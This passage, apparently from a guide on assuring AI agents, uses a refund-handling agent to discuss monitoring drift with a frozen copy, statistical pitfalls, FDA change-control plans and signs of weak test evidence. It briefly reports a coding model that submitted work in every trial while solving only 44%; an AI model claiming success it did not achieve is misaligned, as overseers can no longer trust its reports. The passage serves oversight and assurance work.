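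Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it a sample of live inputs. If the copy's answers differ from those of the system in use, the memory that system has accumulated may be the cause. This is an open-loop comparison, like running a new version beside the old one. The shop can use it to compare the two agents' first replies, but to compare whole runs, the shop has to give each agent its own simulated customer.

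Monitoring can also suggest improvements that aren't real. Pan and colleagues analyzed how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode in California between late 2017 and late 2019. They counted these events per mile, because a company that drives more will have more of them even if its cars are just as reliable. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied more than they would have if the events were independent and followed the fitted trend. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the data no longer showed a clear improvement.

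Some uncertainty will remain no matter how much a team tests. Richard and colleagues recommend making someone responsible for each remaining uncertainty and stating when the decision to use the system expires. At the shop, that person needs the authority to switch the agent off.

### What standards and regulators ask

Military testers already retest systems at each level of assembly. According to Richard and colleagues, a 2024 US Defense Department guide recognizes that an assembled AI system can behave in ways that nobody can trace to a single part. They also cite a rule proposed by Australia's Gradient Institute, under which a change to a team's agents or structure would require reviewing the assurance of the whole team, not just retesting the new agent.

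Xing and Lin argue that established software testing methods, such as those in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, fall short for agents. They base this on a comparison of the properties of traditional and agentic systems, and did not try the standard on an agent. Their criticism is a reason to add closed-loop tests, but it doesn't show that the standard's methods are useless for an agent's ordinary software.

Medical devices provide a more detailed example of how to handle changes after approval. In the United States, makers generally have to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes another option for devices that use AI. The maker submits a plan for future changes, and the agency reviews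 it together with the device. According to an earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, the plan should have three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

A maker that follows the approved plan doesn't need a new application for each change. FDA says a significant change outside the plan, or one that doesn't follow the plan's protocol, will probably need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current version of the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an approved plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

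Two of its ideas would suit the refund agent. The maker has to set the acceptance criteria before seeing the results, and the tests have to show that the device, not only the new model, is still safe and effective. The shop could write a similar plan that permits a new model only if it fails at most once in 500 whole runs.

The guidance covers models that update automatically as well as those that people update. It is harder to apply to an agent whose notes change its behavior while its model stays the same, because nobody plans each note in advance. Mirto and colleagues call it an open question how to assess the effects of such changes in agents.

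### Signs of a bad judgment

When a team presents parts that passed their tests as proof that the whole system works, a reviewer can ask which results came from the connected system and who decided whether each run succeeded. Jarmak's review of coding agents found that improvements in one layer often don't improve the final result. In one set of 1,750 runs, a model submitted work in all of its trials, but an external check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

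An average can hide failures in long runs. Suppose 90% of refund claims take about five steps and succeed 99% of the time, while the other 10% take about 50 steps and succeed 70% of the time. The average success rate is 96%, even though three in ten customers with long claims get the wrong result. Pan and colleagues call average task success the least informative form of evidence, because it also hides how severe the failures are and whether they depend on one another. The shop should report success separately for short and long claims, along with the cost of the worst failures.

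A team may also rely on tests of a configuration that it never deployed. The tested agent may have had an empty memory, an older model or a stricter limit on its actions. Suppose the shop tests its agent with two attempts per claim, then allows ten at release to reduce complaints. By the earlier calculation, a bad claim's chance of approval rises from about 2% to 9.6%, even though the agent's model and the policy check are the same ones that passed.
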